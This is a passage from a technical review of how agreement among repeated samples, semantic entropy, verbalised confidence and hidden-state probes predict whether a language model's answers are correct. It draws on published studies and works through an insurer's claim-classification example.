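Results for a newer model are much weaker. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY tested discrete semantic entropy on GPT-5.4 with seven sets of questions, including some that required reading handwritten cheques. The AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, close to chance. Across their tests, all the samples often fell into a single cluster even when the answer was wrong. This happened for 39% of the wrong answers on the set where it was rarest and for 99% on a set of financial summaries.

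Some of this may be due to the clustering. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its content and merged answers whose lists were similar enough, instead of testing entailment. Two summaries that differ only in a company name or an amount could easily be merged. A graded measure computed from the same similarities, without merging, scored 0.75 on the financial summaries and 0.77 on the cheques, compared with 0.49 and 0.50 for the clustered version, so the samples evidently differed in ways that the clustering had erased. On the other five sets, however, the graded measure scored only 0.54 to 0.67, so better clustering alone is unlikely to bring GPT-5.4's scores back up to the 2024 figures.

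## How well does agreement predict correctness, and how many samples are enough?

Each additional sample from a reasoning model costs about as much as the first, so the insurer needs to know how much each one improves the score. The most detailed measurements are from Del and colleagues, who tested three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) with up to 60,000 tokens per run.

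### Two samples or eight

Three of the 17 tasks were in mathematics, eight in STEM subjects from physics to economics, and six in a group labelled humanities, which includes law and business. Most questions were multiple-choice. For each question the researchers generated ten answers, each with a verbalised confidence. To simulate drawing only two samples, they picked two of the ten at random for every question, computed the scores and measured the AUROC over the whole task. They repeated this many times and averaged the results, then did the same for five and eight samples. Any two sets of eight drawn from the same ten share at least six answers, so the published error margins at eight are probably too narrow.

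The table gives the average AUROC for the agreement score, verbalised confidence and a combination of the two. With more than one sample, verbalised confidence is the average over the samples that gave the most common answer.

| Subject | Verbalised, 1 sample | Agreement, 2 | Agreement, 8 | Verbalised, 8 | Combined, 2 | Combined, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
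| STEM | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.770 |
| Law only | 0.574 | 0.614 | 0.668 | 0.594 | 0.654 | 0.681 |

Agreement predicts correctness steadily better with more samples, but the sampling takes a lot of compute. In STEM, agreement across five samples gave an AUROC of 0.732, slightly lower than the AUROC from a single run in which the model stated its confidence.

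Agreement does poorly with two samples partly because the score can then take only two values, 1 if the answers match and 0.5 if they don't. Suppose the two samples match for a share $a$ of the questions that the model gets right and a share $b$ of those it gets wrong. Since ties count half,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}$$

The 0.706 in mathematics therefore means that the samples matched about 41 percentage points more often when the answer was right than when it was wrong. In law the difference was only 23 points.

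Verbalised confidence had its lowest AUROC of the 17 tasks in law, and taking eight samples barely improved it. Agreement worked better in law but reached only 0.668. This is a problem for the insurer, because deciding whether an exclusion for gradual seepage applies is more like a law question than a maths problem. Del and colleagues conclude that agreement does not overtake verbalised confidence within eight samples. That holds for the three subject averages, but with eight samples agreement was ahead in law, physics, engineering and the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

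### Combining agreement with verbalised confidence

The combined score is a plain average of the agreement score $A$ and the averaged verbalised confidence $V$:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}V$$

Suppose two runs on the ceiling claim both give the answer "sudden escape of water", with stated confidences of 90% and 80%. Then $A$ is 1, $V$ is 0.85 and the combined score is 0.925. If the runs on another claim disagree, the program picks one of the two answers at random. If that answer has a stated confidence of 90%, the combined score is 0.70.

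With two samples, this average had a higher AUROC in all three subject groups than either signal alone had with eight. This was also true in 14 of the 17 individual tasks, all except law, the AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions. Six more samples raised the average's AUROC by 0.042 in mathematics and about 0.02 elsewhere. Del and colleagues therefore recommend two samples and the combined score. Any mixture that gave both signals some weight performed about equally well.

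The combination works partly because verbalised confidence breaks ties. Two matching samples always get an agreement score of 1, whether the model was 60% or 99% confident, but averaging agreement with verbalised confidence can rank such cases. Del and colleagues also found that the correlation between the two signals' rankings of the questions was lowest with few samples and rose as they added more, which fits a large early gain followed by small ones.

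They also report that the combination helps most in mathematics, where it raises the AUROC by 0.129 over verbalised confidence from one sample, compared with 0.064 in the other two groups. Much of that difference comes from the AIME, which has only 60 problems but counts as much in the average as a task with 1,351. One model solved about 96% of them, so its AUROC there depends on two or three wrong answers. Without the AIME, the gain in mathematics is about 0.079.

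Another way to use the extra computation is to have the model reread its reasoning and rate it. Del and colleagues tried three versions of this. The best reached 0.738 in mathematics, compared with 0.732 for simply asking the model for its confidence, and none gave nearly as large a gain as a second sample.

Methods that combine several signals also did well under most conditions in a broader comparison, though no method was best under all of them. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 methods on four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. All the methods need only a model's text, and those that sample repeatedly drew five answers per question.

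One of these methods, DiNCo, also corrects a common fault in verbalised confidence. A model might state 90% confidence in "sudden escape of water" and, when asked about the rival explanation, 60% in "gradual seepage". If only one can be true, the two figures should total no more than 100%. DiNCo divides the first figure by the total of 150%, which lowers it from 90% to 60%, and then averages the result with a measure of agreement.

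### Why long reasoning changes the value of a sample

Most earlier research on sampling used models that answered after little or no reasoning. Del and colleagues give three reasons why its results might not carry over:

- A reasoning model may try and reject several solutions within a single run. One sample can then already contain some of the doubt that would otherwise show up only as disagreement between samples.
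- The model states its confidence after this long search, so verbalised confidence and agreement might overlap more than they used to, or less.
- Developers train reasoning models by rewarding answers that a program can check, and most of that training is in mathematics. The signals may therefore behave differently in other subjects.

To test the effect of reasoning length, they ran gpt-oss-20b with its reasoning effort set to low and to high, and compared the scores at equal total numbers of tokens. With long reasoning, agreement was a markedly weaker predictor of correctness in mathematics, physics and psychology, while verbalised confidence remained a strong one. Part of the gap arises because the same number of tokens covers many short runs but only a few long ones. The second concern was less serious, because even after long reasoning the two signals differed enough that combining them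 worked better than using either alone.

### Tests on commercial models

These three models are small by commercial standards, and evidence on larger ones is patchier. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) reports that, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreement measured by the similarity of the answers' wording had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.78 on five benchmarks. Those figures are close to Del and colleagues' results for agreement, and mostly well above the 0.48 to 0.62 that the BNY researchers found for semantic entropy on GPT-5.4.

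*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, drawing 50 answers to each question. It measured calibration, not AUROC. Across five models and three sets of difficult questions, the expected calibration error of the agreement score ranged from 0.18 to 0.69. On one set of short factual questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average agreement score of 0.835 but was right only 48% of the time. Taking more samples cannot close a gap like that, because it only measures more precisely how often the model repeats itself, and the model repeats many of its errors.

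Agreement was still better calibrated than verbalised confidence in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. The comparison is somewhat unfair to verbalised confidence because the researchers recorded 100% confidence whenever their program could not find a stated figure. The result does not contradict Del and colleagues, because a better-calibrated score can still be worse at ranking answers.

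No published study appears to have measured how AUROC changes with the number of samples for the frontier models of late 2026. The insurer could measure this itself by running its chosen model ten times on each of a few hundred settled claims and resampling the answers as Del and colleagues did.

### How small samples distort the scores

With few samples, the agreement score tends to be too high and entropy too low, so both make the model look more certain than it is.

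Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested a remedy for the agreement score that splits the samples in two. The score becomes the share of the second half that matches the most common answer in the first half. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. With ten samples, the ordinary score averages about 0.65, which is too high. The split score averages about 0.54, which is too low, because the 40% answer is sometimes the most common among the first five samples. In the experiments with 50 samples, splitting lowered the calibration error in all 15 combinations, but never by more than 0.02.

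Small batches of samples tend to underestimate entropy because they miss some meanings. A meaning that the model produces 10% of the time is absent from about 35% of batches of ten and 59% of batches of five. For example, if a model gives each of two answers half the time, the true entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. With two samples, half of all pairs match and give an estimate of zero, while the other half give 0.69, so the average estimate is 0.35.

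The correction by McCabe and colleagues starts by estimating how much of the model's output the sample covers. With $n$ samples and $f_1$ meanings that appear only once, the estimated coverage is

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

For the ceiling claim's 7–2–1 split, this is 0.9. The entropy formula then multiplies each observed share $\hat p_i$ by the coverage and divides each term by the probability that a meaning this common would appear in the sample at all:

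$$\hat H = -\sum_i \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \,\ln(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat C \hat p_i)^n}$$

The single "storm" answer contributes 0.23 nats to the ordinary entropy and 0.35 to the corrected one.

The coverage estimate fails when all ten answers differ, because it falls to zero. McCabe and colleagues' own version therefore also estimates the number of meanings with the soft count from Lin and colleagues' network method. It uses the larger of the two estimates, or the soft count alone when every answer differs. With ten samples, this cut the mean squared error of the entropy estimate by about a third on questions based on Wikipedia and by more than half on biomedical ones.

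A better entropy estimate is useful to the insurer only if it better separates wrong answers from right ones. In McCabe and colleagues' tests, their estimate did so better than the other direct estimates of semantic entropy, including the one that uses token probabilities, which has the same downward bias. The estimated number of meanings alone did better still, and it is easier to explain to a claims handler. None of the models they tested had more than 12 billion parameters. They also caution that clustering errors can instead raise the entropy, as when a program splits one meaning into two.

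Another approach is to get more information from each sample. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that needed 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

### Stopping early

A fixed number of samples wastes money on easy questions. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, proposed adaptive consistency, which draws one answer at a time and stops when the leading answer is unlikely to lose its lead. After each run, the program counts the votes for the leader, $v_1$, and for the runner-up, $v_2$. Let $\theta$ be the leader's long-run share of the votes between these two, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. The probability that the leader really is the more common answer is then

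$$P\left(\theta > \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} \theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}{\int_{0}^{1} \theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}$$

Sampling stops once this probability exceeds 0.95 or the program reaches a limit, which was 40 samples for the reasoning tasks. If all the answers agree, the formula reduces to $1 - 2^{-(v_1+1)}$. That is 0.94 after three answers and 0.97 after four, so the program never stops before the fourth answer. If one answer differs, the program needs six matching answers to stop before the limit. The 7–2–1 split gives 0.945, just below the threshold.

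Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 sets of reasoning and programming problems with three older models. On average, the rule used 3.3 times fewer samples than a fixed number, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. The reduction depends on how often a model's answers agree. GPT-3.5 needed an average of 10 samples instead of 40, while the weaker Vicuna-13B needed about 22.

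These results concern the accuracy of the vote. The rule is less suitable for producing confidence scores, because a model that gives an answer 70% of the time will give it four times in a row in about 24% of cases. The program then stops with an agreement score of 1, the same score as for an answer that the model gives every time. Sampling one answer at a time also takes longer than sampling them all at once. For the insurer's review queue, two samples with verbalised confidence would be cheaper than the rule's minimum of four.

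Later methods use other evidence to decide when to stop sampling, and some need more access to the model. According to *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026), one simple rule stops when all the answers in a recent window agree, while a more elaborate method, ReASC, also uses the token probabilities of each solution. Other methods divide a fixed sampling budget among many questions and give more samples to the uncertain ones. This approach would suit an insurer that processes its claims overnight in one batch.

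Weighting the votes can also reduce the number of samples needed. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) describes a method that weights each vote by the model's estimate of how likely the answer is to be true. It matched the accuracy of ordinary voting with over 40% fewer samples on average. Weighting by the probability of the whole solution did not help in the original self-consistency experiments.

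*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) samples one solution in words and another as a computer program. If the two results match, sampling can stop. This method would suit adding up repair invoices but not interpreting an exclusion clause.

Checking the votes after every run also gives a lead that arises by chance many opportunities to cross the threshold. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites two methods, MMC and CITE, that use anytime-valid inference, a branch of statistics whose error guarantees hold no matter how often one checks the data.

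### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

As a language model processes text, it represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, showed that a simple classifier can estimate semantic entropy from these numbers without repeated sampling. Training such a probe takes four steps:

1. For each training question, generate one answer by always taking the likeliest token, and save a hidden state.
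2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute their semantic entropy.
3. Label the question "high" or "low", using the cut-off that makes the entropies within each group as similar as possible.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state.

If $h$ is the hidden state, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constant that the regression learns, the probe's output is

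$$\Pr(\text{high entropy} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The probe can be trained on questions without their correct answers. Once trained, it adds almost no computation to a single run of the model. It can also use the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, but it then performs slightly worse.

The probes detected high semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. Some of the highest values came from a set of biomedical questions that included many yes-or-no items. Such items tend to have low entropy, so the probe may have learned only to detect the question type. A more convincing test added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training had included no such passages.

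Predicting whether an answer is correct is harder. Kossen and colleagues compared their semantic entropy probes with similar probes trained directly on right and wrong answers. The two did about equally well on familiar kinds of questions. On new kinds, the semantic entropy probes had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model, but they did not match semantic entropy computed from ten samples. A probe can be no better than its target, so these probes would also do poorly on newer open models if semantic entropy works as weakly there as it did on GPT-5.4.

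| Method | Runs per question | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with verbalised confidence | 2 | A prompt that asks for confidence, and answers that a program can match |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Usually 10 | A model that judges whether answers mean the same |
| Adaptive consistency | 4 to 40 | Answers that a program can match, and time to run samples in sequence |
| Semantic entropy probe | 1 | Access to hidden states, and about ten samples for each training question |

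Commercial services generally do not reveal hidden states, so the insurer could use a probe only with an open model that it runs itself. With a commercial model, the method in the first row is the cheapest choice for claims with a fixed list of labels.

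## Why do repeated samples agree on wrong answers?

Suppose the adjuster's notes on the ceiling claim mention a burst pipe from an earlier claim at the same address, and the model mistakes that pipe for the cause of the new damage. If it makes this mistake on every run, ten samples give ten matching wrong answers and an agreement score of 1. The *Nature* team warned that semantic entropy would miss such errors. The insurer needs to know how common they are, and whether rewording the question or asking a different model would reveal them.

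### What a vote converges to

Drawing more samples shows more precisely which answer a model prefers, but voting helps only if that answer is right. Take a question with two possible answers, and let $p$ be the probability that a single sample is right. A vote over an odd number $n$ of independent samples is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is 0.4, all three samples are right with probability $0.4^3 = 0.064$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 = 0.288$. A majority vote of three is therefore right 35% of the time and a vote of five 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample.

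| Samples in the vote | Vote is right, if one sample is right 60% of the time | Vote is right, if one sample is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

The two columns are mirror images, so a 7–3 split is equally likely on both kinds of question. The insurer cannot tell from the votes which kind it has. Agreement can predict correctness only if models tend to have stronger preferences when they are right than when they are wrong.

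With more than two options, accuracy on a single sample doesn't determine whether the vote will be right. When the right answer has a probability of 35%, a large enough vote will almost always be right if three wrong answers share the rest equally, but almost always wrong if one wrong answer has 45%.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, calculated how many samples a vote needs before it reliably finds the model's most probable answer, $a^*$. If there are $k$ possible answers and the two most probable ones differ in probability by $\delta$, the simplest of their bounds is

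$$\Pr(\hat a \neq a^*) \le (k-1)\,e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

If the model assigns three labels to a claim with probabilities 70%, 20% and 10%, $\delta$ is 0.5, and 30 samples are enough to find $a^*$ with 95% confidence. If the probabilities are 45%, 35% and 20%, the bound requires 738 samples, though fewer would often be enough because the bound is conservative. It also assumes that the samples are independent and that one answer is strictly more probable than the rest.

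The guarantee covers only what the model would most often say. At one point Cordero-Encinar and Duncan call the winning answer "correct", but they mean only that it equals $a^*$. In their experiments on a set of competition maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an accuracy of 61.6% with votes of 10 samples and 62.2% with votes of either 50 or 100. The extra samples made the winner more certain but still left more than a third of the answers wrong. The same limit applies to both anytime-valid stopping methods mentioned earlier. MMC comes from Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's paper, and the abstract of *CITE* describes its certificate as "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness".

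### Errors that appear in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a model's answer at temperature 0 with 15 more sampled at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers had the same meaning, judged by two-way entailment, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

They then counted both kinds in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent ones. Larger models are still more accurate overall, but a greater share of their errors are ones that sampling cannot reveal. This may partly explain why semantic entropy did so poorly on GPT-5.4 in the BNY tests.

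Tan and colleagues also measured how well four kinds of detector separated each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the model's hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

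The first row follows almost directly from the definition, because a measure of agreement will miss errors selected for having all samples agree. The other rows are more informative because those methods don't compare samples, yet all did worse on self-consistent errors. The models' other signs of doubt therefore also tend to be weaker on these errors. The probe kept much of its ability to detect errors, but it needs an open model and answers already marked right or wrong.

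### High agreement on hard questions

Ding provides the largest set of measurements. In a graduate computer science course, 53 students each drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, 265,000 samples in total. The questions came from the AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

On GPQA, GPT-4.1 reached an agreement score of at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Its error rate over all cases was 52%, so accepting only high-agreement answers would have reduced the error rate by just four percentage points. On the same questions, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate and its samples agreed less often, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were still wrong. Ding suggests that post-training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer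 more likely to be right, but did not test this explanation.

Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. If a model tends to pick option C whenever it is uncertain, repeated samples will agree on C whatever it contains. To test this, Ding took 48 of the questions, put the options in two new random orders and drew another 50 answers for each order. GPT-4.1 chose the same content in all three orders on only 56% of the questions, and mini on 35%. Both models picked option D about 15% of the time, although it was correct for a quarter of the questions.

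Position cannot explain all of the agreement. On 28% of the GPQA questions put to GPT-4.1, every student who ran the question got a confident wrong answer, even though the students had written their own prompts. Ding also put the questions to three Claude models. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, compared with about five expected by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched GPT-4.1 on 10 of 15 such questions. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 6 of 12, which could be chance. The answer key is probably wrong for a few questions, and models that all chose the correct answer to one of these would appear to share an error.

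The main study's data came from student coursework. The students may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions or the dates of the runs. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with one prompt and versions dated April 2025. GPT-4.1 and mini each answered 48% correctly, but GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent (average agreement of 0.89 against 0.82). The age of the models is a more serious limitation, since GPT-4.1 is well behind those of late 2026 and the main study included no model trained to reason at length.

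### Questions on which voting lowers accuracy

In the two-option example, voting lowered accuracy because the model preferred the wrong answer. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens with two small models on GPQA Diamond by comparing the accuracy of a single sample with that of a 64-sample vote on each question. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses. Voting added as much as 70 percentage points on some questions.

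The models' low accuracy makes these counts less surprising. Voting over Qwen's samples gave the right answer on only about 37% of the questions, so its most common answer must have been wrong on most of the others. Llama's accuracy on single samples was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The most common answer from a model this inaccurate will usually be wrong, and the percentages don't show how often voting would hurt a model that answers most questions correctly.

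Both models' samples often agreed on wrong answers. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the winning answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% and 33.9% in the two lower agreement bands. Llama's most consistent answers were right only 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than its least consistent ones. Bahuguna tested a rule that accepts an early vote when agreement is high and otherwise draws all 64 samples. It saved about a third of the samples but did not improve accuracy.

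The first version of the paper said that this rule and a similar one based on token entropy both failed because confidence does not track correctness. Bahuguna later withdrew that explanation. The entropy rule had averaged over about 600 tokens of reasoning, only one of which was the answer, so it mostly measured how predictable the prose was. Bahuguna then measured confidence at the answer token itself, by comparing the probability of the chosen letter with that of the next most likely one. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the model typically favoured the chosen letter by odds of hundreds of millions to one. Its reasoning seems to have already determined the answer, right or wrong, by the time it writes the letter. This measure separated right answers from wrong ones slightly across different questions, but it gave no detectable help in choosing between conflicting samples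 for the same question.

None of this explains why agreement fails, since agreement is calculated from the answers alone. The revised paper leaves that question open.

### How much a favourite answer explains

Samples could agree on a wrong answer because the model tends to give that answer to the question, so most independent runs produce it. Or something could push all the samples in one batch toward the same answer, making them agree more often than independent runs would. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*.

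They needed several batches of samples for each question. Taking one batch whose vote was wrong, they used the other batches to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then simulated new batches by drawing answers independently with those probabilities, kept the simulated batches whose vote was also wrong, and compared the average agreement:

$$\phi = \frac{\text{agreement in simulated wrong votes}}{\text{agreement in real wrong votes}}$$

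If the model's other batches suggest that it gives the wrong answer "burst pipe" about 64% of the time, simulated batches will have an agreement of roughly 0.64. If the real batch's agreement is also 0.64, $\phi$ is 1 and the model's preference for "burst pipe" explains all of the agreement. If the real batch's agreement is 0.8, $\phi$ is 0.8 and a fifth of the agreement remains unexplained.

For five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, $\phi$ was between 1.00 and 1.06 on both GPQA and the AIME. The small excess over 1 comes from estimating the preferences from only three other batches. A fixed preference for each question is therefore enough to explain these models' agreement on wrong answers. For the GPT-4.1 family, $\phi$ was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on the AIME.

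The GPT-4.1 figures come from Ding's students, so they may reflect the data more than the models. If one student's prompt leads the model to favour 12 and another's leads it to favour 15, pooling their batches makes both preferences look weaker than they were, and the simulation then produces too little agreement. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues let the preferences vary between batches, the simulation produced more than enough agreement on the AIME. The open models all ran with one fixed prompt, so the study cannot show whether the gap comes from the models or from how people ran them.

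The analysis also assumes a favourite answer without explaining it. It cannot show whether a model prefers "burst pipe" because of its training data, the wording of the question or an option that merely looks plausible. Tan and colleagues list common misconceptions in training data as a possible cause that still needs testing.

### Rewording and reordering

If the most likely answer depends on the wording of the question or the order of the options, changing these between samples should reduce the agreement. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested this at the investment company Vanguard with GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They took 200 questions from each of four finance question sets, including professional exams, and applied ten kinds of change to them, with three variants for each kind. Some changes were superficial, such as reordering or relabelling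 the options or paraphrasing the question. Others added irrelevant text or translated the question. They then measured how consistently each model answered the original and its variants.

Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In more than three quarters of these, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. No kind of change stood out as a good way to expose errors.

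Reordering is still worth doing. The insurer's plan already involves at least two samples, so listing the labels in a different order each time requires no extra ones, and Ding's experiment suggests that it can reveal when samples agree because of a label's position. Developers should compare the content of the answers, not the letters. Reordering can also lower accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 50% to 29% in Ding's small test, although the margins of error overlap.

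Another way to reword a question is to ask about the opposite claim. The insurer could ask in one run whether the escape of water was sudden and in another whether it was gradual. If the model says yes both times, the insurer knows, without looking up the right answer, that at least one of the two is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied this check to pairs drawn from 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using five sets of true and false claims. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. It misses cases in which a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent with each other.

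### Asking a different model

A second model may not favour the same wrong answers as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share wrong answers, using several hundred models on two public leaderboards. On one, with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

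Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Models from Google and the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Legal questions, which resemble the insurer's coverage decisions, seem to produce even more overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives the general limit that if every model in a group fails on the same questions, and these make up a share $\beta$ of the total, no vote among the models can be right more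 than $1-\beta$ of the time. For 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, $\beta$ was 5.2% on a set of maths problems and 12.7% on GPQA questions answered without seeing the options, which removes the chance of a lucky guess.

The insurer, however, would use the second model to flag errors, not to outvote the first. What matters then is how often both models make the same mistake. For claims that are either true or false, let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues use the standard formula for the share that both accept:

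$$\text{FA} = e_1 e_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. The formula then gives the following results:

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | First model's errors that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |

The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 are the averages Gorbett and colleagues found for same-family and cross-family pairs. They used a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its hidden states. In practice, changing the family helped even less than the table suggests. Both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in cross-family pairs. With another type of classifier, the share was slightly higher in cross-family pairs. In the example, lowering both error rates from 20% to 15% with the correlation still at 0.36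 would reduce the shared errors from 9.8% to 6.8%. A more accurate second model would therefore probably help the insurer more than one from a different family.

Other results look more favourable. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. When a model's repeated answers agreed, they found more disagreement between models if the answer was wrong. Adding that disagreement to the uncertainty score improved its ranking of the answers.

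These findings are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, whose 60% figure covers only questions that both models get wrong. Suppose the second model answers correctly on 70% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and repeats the first model's answer on 60% of the rest. Only $0.3 \times 0.6$, or 18%, of the first model's errors then go unflagged. Llama 3.1 70B was also five times the size of the model it was checking, so it could presumably answer many of the questions that the smaller model got wrong. The comparison does add review work, because a claim that the first model got right also goes to a handler if the second model gets it wrong.

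With open models, Tan and colleagues also gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. Combining this probe with the original one raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors for all eight pairings of model and question set, from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The second model's size again seemed to matter more than its family. On Qwen2.5-7B's science answers, the original probe alone had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a large Qwen model raised it to 0.869 and adding a large Llama model raised it to 0.879, while adding small models gave at most 0.845.

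### Why agreement can still predict correctness

These findings are compatible with the results of Del and colleagues, whose reasoning models reached an AUROC of 0.79 in mathematics from agreement over eight samples. A score can rank right answers above wrong ones fairly well even if most errors have high agreement, as long as right answers have high agreement even more often. The Vanguard data show both patterns. Only 5.8% of the high-consistency answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest, but most errors were still highly consistent because nearly 90% of all answers were.

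The same calculation for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, using Ding's figures, gives a very different error rate among the answers that a threshold would accept:

| | GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | GPT-4.1, GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| All answers that are wrong | 8.7% | 52% |
| Wrong answers with high agreement | 60% | about 71% |
| Right answers with high agreement | 93% | about 83% |
| High-agreement answers that are wrong | 5.8% | 48% |
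| AUROC of a simple high/low score | 0.66 | about 0.56 |

The comparison is rough because one study measured agreement across rewordings and the other across repeated samples. Still, most of the gap between 5.8% and 48% comes from the first row. If the finance models' agreement had separated right answers from wrong ones just as well, but 52% of their answers had been wrong, about 41% of the high-agreement answers would have been wrong. A high agreement score therefore means little without knowing how accurate the model is on that kind of question.

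Reasoning before answering may also make agreement more informative. When Ding's students had GPT-4.1 mini write out its reasoning, the error rate among its high-agreement GPQA answers fell from 39% to 28%, partly because the model became more accurate. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that their maths models' votes were more divided on harder problems, although the models were not shown the difficulty ratings. Bahuguna cites an experiment by Iwase and colleagues that cut reasoning models' solutions short and had the models finish them again. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the models reached the same answer again more often when the original solution was correct, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.80. Bahuguna could not extend the voting study to reasoning models because the three candidates were unavailable or used too many tokens for the budget.

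Del and colleagues' combined score includes verbalised confidence, which can still distinguish between claims on which all the samples agree. However, the P(True) results above suggest that such self-assessments are also less reliable on self-consistent errors.

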